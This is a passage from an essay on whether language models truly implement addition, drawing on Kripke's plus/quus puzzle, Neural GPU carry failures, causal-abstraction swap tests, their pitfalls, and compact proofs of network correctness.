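People learn arithmetic long before research mathematics, so a system that can prove theorems but not add reliably seems paradoxical. The contrast comes partly from comparing different models, since those that Bie and colleagues tested are older than the ones behind the proofs of late 2026. But the same contrast existed in 2025, when models from Google and OpenAI won medals at international mathematics competitions while leading models from the same companies made mistakes in long sums.

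An error is easier to fix in a proof than in a sum. A theorem usually has many possible proofs, and a mathematician or model can repair a faulty step without giving up the main idea. A sum has only one correct answer, and a model that writes it from left to right can't go back to change a digit.

Checking makes an even larger difference. In July 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. The proof checker Lean rejects such text, so a model that uses it can detect a failed step and try again.

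Suppose a model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time. Without any checks, it would complete 20 steps about once in 27,000 attempts. If a program checks every step and the same model can try each one up to ten times, it will complete all 20 steps 99.8 per cent of the time, provided its attempts are independent. In Bie and colleagues' test, most models had to answer without any checks. The version of Gemini that could run code had a tool for calculating sums exactly, and it made few mistakes.

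Checking can't explain how a model finds a proof. Lean can show that a step is wrong but not which step to try next, and there are far too many possible steps to guess blindly. Proving a theorem therefore depends mainly on choosing promising steps, while adding 100-digit numbers unaided depends on carrying out known steps exactly, so a system can be much better at one than at the other.

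## What would count as a complete abstract representation

Testing a model on more and longer sums would not be enough to show that it has the complete, abstract procedure Marcus asks for. As the philosopher Saul Kripke explained in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, any finite list of correct sums fits addition but also fits infinitely many other rules.

### Plus and quus

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's example. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. This person now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, which Kripke called quus:

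$$x\ \text{quus}\ y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are below } 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If so, the person should have answered 5. Every sum they have done fits both functions, so nobody can refute the sceptic by pointing to their past answers. Kripke thought the suggestion was wild, but asked what fact about the person makes it false.

The same ambiguity affects real networks, such as Marcus's copying network, whose training examples fitted two different rules.

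One reply to Kripke is that the person learned a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can also give a deviant reading to the words or symbols in that instruction.

Another proposal is that the person means addition because they are disposed to give the sum whenever anyone asks. This has three problems. Nobody can respond to numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so a person's dispositions don't distinguish addition from a function that differs from it only for such numbers. People also make systematic mistakes. Someone who never carries will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if dispositions fix meaning, that answer is correct for whatever function they mean. Finally, knowing what someone is disposed to answer doesn't establish what they should answer under the rule.

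David Lewis replied that addition is a more natural function than quus, whose definition joins two unrelated cases. Paul Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. In his own solution, offered on behalf of Wittgenstein, Kripke gives up the search for a fact inside the person. On this account, we say that people mean addition when their answers usually agree with ours and their mistakes look like slips in our procedure. Other philosophers hold that meaning addition is a basic fact that nothing simpler explains.

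We can judge whether a pupil can multiply without refuting Kripke's sceptic. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a post by a philosophy teacher, points out that schools do this with exams, and that the standard is low. A nine-year-old who could multiply four-digit numbers perfectly would pass. OpenAI's o1-mini could do that too, but it got only 69.2 per cent of products right when one number had six digits and the other eight. Many people would also make mistakes at that length. The post concludes that scores are poor evidence of rule-following and that the mechanism producing the answers would be better evidence.

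Kripke considered the reply that a person embodies an adding machine, but objected that real machines are finite and break down, and that we can't call an output a malfunction unless we already know which function the machine should compute. This is less of a problem in the dispute about language models, because it concerns only a few specific alternatives to addition, such as a table of answers or a rough estimate. These work differently inside, so researchers can look for the differences.

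### Why random tests mislead

Random addition tests hardly ever check whether a system can carry through ten columns in a row. A column passes along a carry when its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so ten given columns all add up to 9 once in ten billion random sums. A random 100-digit sum has about one chance in 250 million of requiring a carry through ten columns in a row, and a test of 10,000 such sums has about one chance in 25,000 of including one that does.

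The Neural GPU shows how misleading this can be. It applies the same weights repeatedly, more times for longer inputs, so it could in principle repeat a step as often as a calculation requires. Its designers, Kaiser and Sutskever, reported in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) that its multiplication "generalizes perfectly" up to about 2,000 binary digits, the longest numbers they could test.

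A year later, *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) tested adding networks on numbers chosen to be difficult. The networks got more than 99 per cent of random sums right at lengths far beyond those in their training. But when the researchers trained a decimal adder 1,121 times from different random starting points, the error rate in 94 per cent of the runs passed 50 per cent once a carry had to travel 7 to 9 digits. About 5 per cent of the networks lasted to at least 33 digits, and the best lasted to 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding one that could carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million runs.

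Adding long carries to the training examples helped only with carries up to the length of those examples. Networks trained on 20-digit numbers could usually carry across 20 digits but not across 30.

Multiplication failed on odder inputs. A network that was right on more than 99 per cent of random 100-digit products could multiply 2 by 2, but not when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network got 38 of the 100 products of single digits wrong when the digits were padded in this way. Different networks failed on different padded products, so averaging several networks would remove those errors, but all of them failed on long carries.

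These networks had learned something like quus, a function that matches addition except when a carry runs through many digits. Anyone who knows what makes addition hard could have discovered this with a single sum, such as 999,999,999,999 + 1. But even well-chosen tests rule out only the failures that someone has thought of.

### Range, notation and reuse

An algorithm has to be correct over its whole range, so we first have to state that range. Correctness is not enough, because a table of every three-digit sum would also be correct over its range. Millière and Buckner describe Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment, in which a machine holds intelligent conversations by looking up every possible exchange in a database. The machine would behave perfectly, but nobody would credit it with a general method.

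A complete abstract representation must also work regardless of how frequent an input is, since this follows from the definition of a rule. Whether it must work regardless of notation is more debatable. A pocket calculator accepts only its own keys, and most people who can add would be slow at first if letters replaced the digits. But we expect a person to be able to translate the letters, so that once they know hyr stands for 478, they can add using their usual method.

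Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make a similar point about a child who sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. A general method should extend from shapes and faces to arrows, because the child only has to recognise whether two arrows point the same way. If the child's method doesn't extend, it was narrower than the original test suggested. A model that fails with new symbols may therefore lack the procedure, or it may have the procedure but fail to translate the symbols into the form it uses.

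A mechanism that works for bare numbers, months and hours can't depend on what the numbers count, so reuse across such tasks is good evidence of abstraction. Llama-3.1-8B reuses addition neurons across all three. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Large Language Models* reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, performs substantially different computations on closely related problems with two numbers. This is evidence against a single abstract procedure in Gemma, but reuse can't be a strict requirement for abstraction, because people who know long addition still work out 99 + 57 by adding 100 and subtracting 1.

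### Swapping the carry

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction, a theory that turns Marcus's test of matching intermediate states into an experiment. Researchers first write the algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from others. For two-digit addition, one variable is the carry. They then ask what the algorithm would output if the carry came from a different sum.

| Sum | Ones digit | Carry | Tens digit | Answer |
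|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 91 |
| 18 + 11 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| 27 + 64, with the carry from 18 + 11 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 81 |

Next, they run the network on both sums and copy the part that supposedly holds the carry from one run into the other. If that part really is the carry, the network should answer 81. This is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that give the predicted answer measures how well the network matches the algorithm. The formal condition is

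$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

*L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is a change to the network. The function *ω* translates that change into a change to the algorithm, and *τ* translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as making the corresponding change to the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this agreement doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires a separate part of the network for each variable.

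Those parts are rarely groups of whole neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network had learned the task with two pairs, but no set of its neurons matched the variables of the expected algorithm. The researchers found a match after they rotated the axes along which they measured the network's activity, much as one can give a map position by its distance north-east and north-west instead of north and east.

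Geiger and colleagues also use three conditions for saying that a state represents something. A state represents the carry only if it contains information about whether a carry is due, the network uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The last condition raises Kripke's puzzle again. Suppose a network follows long addition except that its carry is wrong for one pair of digits. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, so strictly speaking the network implements that algorithm. To call the exception a mistake, we need a reason to prefer ordinary addition as the description. The reason may be that ordinary addition is simpler and better predicts the network's behaviour in new cases, or that a larger system containing the network treats the exception as an error and tends to correct it.

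### Mappings that do the work themselves

The swap test depends on what researchers may count as "the part that holds the carry". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any reversible function of the network's activity, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. The proof assumes that one could list all possible inputs, that every layer keeps enough information to tell them apart, and that some state of each layer can produce each output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

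If a layer still contains both numbers, a sufficiently complicated function can recover them, compute the algorithm's answer, and return a state that makes the network give that answer. The algorithm is then in the function the researchers supplied.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using sentences in which Kristi gives something to a friend and the model has to supply the friend's name. An algorithm for the task scored perfectly in the swap test even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that a loose enough definition of running a program is trivially easy to meet.

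Researchers have proposed several restrictions. One is to allow only simple functions, such as rotations, but this assumes that networks store information in a similarly simple way. Another is to weigh a function's accuracy against its complexity, although nobody has a principled way to set the balance. A third is to require the match to hold for new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their functions on names that had not appeared in training, the match broke down.

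Geiger and colleagues favour this last approach. They accept that even a contrived mapping shows that a system implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but they want an explanation that lets us predict what the system will do in untested cases. This seems right for addition, because the dispute is about what models do with unfamiliar sums.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that simple functions can also mislead when used to look for the carry itself. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right. Rotations had failed to find a carry in the model, but a slightly more flexible linear function seemed to succeed, and swaps like the one from 91 to 81 worked well.

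But the function had joined two unrelated properties of the model. The model's activity differs along one direction between sums with a carry and sums without one. Pushing the activity along another direction raises or lowers the answer by ten. The function used the difference in the first direction to push along the second, a connection that the model did not appear to make. With both directions removed, Llama still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the supposed carry played no role, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The researchers used the same method to "find" an absurd rule of grammar in another model, in which a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

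A successful swap is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Researchers also need to check that removing the supposed variable makes the model worse at addition. Baeumel and colleagues' tests on digit groups are less vulnerable to this illusion because they moved the activity of existing neurons instead of training a function to produce the predicted answers.

### Errors that more time or memory would remove

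If a system has the right method and lacks only resources, giving it more resources should remove its errors. Simon Blackburn used this idea to answer Kripke. He argued that a glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it could never get there, and that a person might similarly be disposed to give the sum of numbers too long to read. Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, but the person might need a brain the size of the universe. She could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't show that she has the potential to do so now.

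His reply suggests that the extra resources allowed in the test must leave the method unchanged. Paper meets this condition because it stores digits without changing how a person adds them. Letting a language model write more text also meets it, but further training does not, because it changes the model's weights.

Repeating the work helps separate slips from faulty methods. If the clerk who gets 99 per cent of columns right does each column three times and takes the majority answer, accuracy on fifty-column sums rises from about 61 to about 98.5 per cent, provided the slips are independent. But repeating the work in the same way would not fix consistent errors. The person who never carries gets 28 for 19 + 19 every time, and Llama 3.3 70B consistently got some sums wrong when the numbers were in one order.

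### Proving that a network is right

A proof can establish that a network is correct on inputs nobody has tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all. Checking them takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network and gives an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent.

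Knowing how the networks work makes shorter proofs possible. Each network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. A proof that treats the network's main components separately takes only about 34 million operations, but guarantees just 95.31 per cent accuracy. Proofs that rely on more of the explanation take a few million operations, and the best of them guarantee about 70 per cent.

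The guarantees are lower because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. The weights contain small irregularities that look like noise and do little harm in practice, but their worst possible effects add up quickly. Gross and colleagues see this as a key obstacle to compact proofs. Because omissions lower the guarantee, it also measures how good the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

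There are far too many long sums to check one by one, so a proof about long addition has to use the structure of the method. Papazov and colleagues did this with the rules they extracted from their network.

### Applying the criteria

The table compares six cases. "Small trained adder" means a network like those of Quirke and colleagues.

| System | Right over the whole range | Indifferent to frequency and notation | Same mechanism across tasks | Carry has a causal role | More time or memory removes errors |
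|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Yes, up to its digit limit | Frequency only | Yes, once someone enters the numbers | Yes, by design | Yes, with room for more digits |
| Adult without paper | Only for short sums | Largely, with practice | Yes | Unknown | Yes, with paper |
| Adult with paper | Apart from slips | Largely, with practice | Yes | Yes, on the page | Mostly, by rechecking |
| Small trained adder | Nearly, at a fixed length | Not notation | Some also subtract | Yes | No |
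| Language model, single pass | No | No | In some cases | Disputed | Only by writing out steps |
| Language model, written working | Depends on the model and length | Partly | Often | Visible in the text, but its influence needs testing | Often, but some errors recur |

A system can have some of the properties in Marcus's phrase "complete, abstract, reliable" without having the others. A calculator is reliable and complete within its range, but it works only with its own keys. An adult with paper can apply one method to any symbols and to numbers of any length, but sometimes makes mistakes. Neither would count as having an algorithm if that required meeting every criterion perfectly. It seems more reasonable to require a method that covers the whole range and whose errors disappear when the system gets more time or memory. How well the system copes with new notation then shows how abstract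 the method is.

The small adder has an algorithm in this sense, but only for numbers of one length. More time would not help it with longer numbers, because it has no way to repeat its steps. Researchers have better evidence about the adder's carries than about the carries of an adult adding without paper, because they can copy a carry from one run of the adder to another, which they can't do with a person's thoughts.

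A language model in a single pass doesn't meet the standard for addition in general. Its accuracy depends on familiar notation, its range is limited, and researchers disagree about whether it carries at all. Writing out the working removes the fixed limit on the number of steps and lets anyone change the carry directly. To run the swap test on a person, someone can erase the small 1 above the tens column in 27 + 64. A person who continues from there will write 81 instead of 91.

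The same test is easy to run on a model, but the result is harder to interpret. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* warns that a model's written working is also output and may not show how the model reached its answer. If a researcher deletes the carry and the model still answers 91, it may have ignored its working, or it may have restored the missing 1, as a careful person would. Longer sums would help distinguish these two cases, because a model that can't do a sum in a single pass has to use its working or redo it to get the right answer.
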